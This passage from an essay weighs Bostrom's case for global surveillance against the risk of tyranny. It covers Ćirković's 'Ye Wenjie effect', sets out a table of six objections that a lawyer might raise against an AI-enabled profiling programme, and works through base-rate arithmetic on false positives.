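*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the global government and surveillance Nick Bostrom discusses as protection against dangerous technology would themselves be a catastrophic risk. States have caused most of the events that came closest to Bostrom's definition of devastation, including mass killings of their own people. The essay also argues that new technology can supply antidotes. For instance, cheap vaccines could protect people against an engineered disease without anyone watching every laboratory.

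The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, worries that surveillance would create more attackers. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after a totalitarian movement kills her father and persecutes her. But by Bostrom's arithmetic, on the assumptions above, doubling the number of willing attackers adds only about 5 percentage points to the risk, so this can't be the main objection to surveillance that would stop nearly all attackers. Ćirković offers his ideas as additions to Bostrom's, and also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones.

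If permanent tyranny would be as bad as devastation, a worldwide system is worth building only if it lowers the risk of devastation by more than it raises the risk of tyranny. Where checks are weak, it raises the risk of tyranny more, so the lawyer has more reason than most people to refuse. But Bostrom's argument mainly supports a narrow ability to stop acts that almost everyone condemns. One of his examples is letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Someone who opposes the panopticon could easily support that, even though it would require a new state power.

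### The six objections and one proposed power

In the statement Thompson quotes, Amodei shares Ball's worry that AI could turn the personal records agencies buy into a profile of anyone. Suppose a bill required one agency to build such a profile of every adult in the country to find people planning attacks. The lawyer at first thinks she should oppose it.

| Objection | What it changes | Verdict or method |
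|---|---|---|
| Resistance leaves the cause in place | She should seek a law that binds every agency, and not rely on a company refusing to build the system | Method |
| No limit will hold | She should try to stop brokers from selling the records, because agencies can't buy what nobody sells | Method, unless every limit would fail at once |
| Resistance blocks good powers too | She should consider a version that covers only named suspects and needs a judge's approval | Verdict on the narrower version |
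| Resisters overrule elected leaders | A supplier that nobody can replace should ask Congress to decide, while citizens can campaign as they like | Method |
| Taking part lends legitimacy | If she thinks the agency itself is illegitimate, she can sue it or support privacy tools instead of negotiating the bill | Method |
| Some dangers need a stronger state | She should support the programme if it is the only defence against a weapon that anyone could make | Verdict, if the danger exists |

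The objections that change her verdict are about what the power would do, and the others are mostly about who should resist it and how. Futility is a special case because, if no limit could delay the programme even for a year, she should spend her time on something else even though the programme would be no less harmful.

The terms attached to a power can change whether it is worth granting, because they change the chance of abuse. In the earlier example of a badly checked state, a warrant rule was enough to make a harmful power worthwhile. So the narrower version might deserve her support, provided the limits don't remove most of the benefit.

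The danger objection depends partly on how accurate the programme would be. The United States has about 260 million adults, so if one in a million is a determined attacker, there are 260 of them. A programme that correctly flags 99 percent of attackers and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 257 attackers and 260,000 innocent people, or roughly a thousand innocent people for each attacker.

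Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To reach that ratio, the system could wrongly flag only one innocent person in ten thousand. Investigating people is much less harmful than jailing them, so investigating even a thousand innocent people for every plotter might be justified if each plotter could destroy a city. Today very few could, and most of those who might would need materials or equipment that the state can control without keeping a file on everyone else. If somebody invented a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery, those controls would fail, and the lawyer would have to reconsider the programme.
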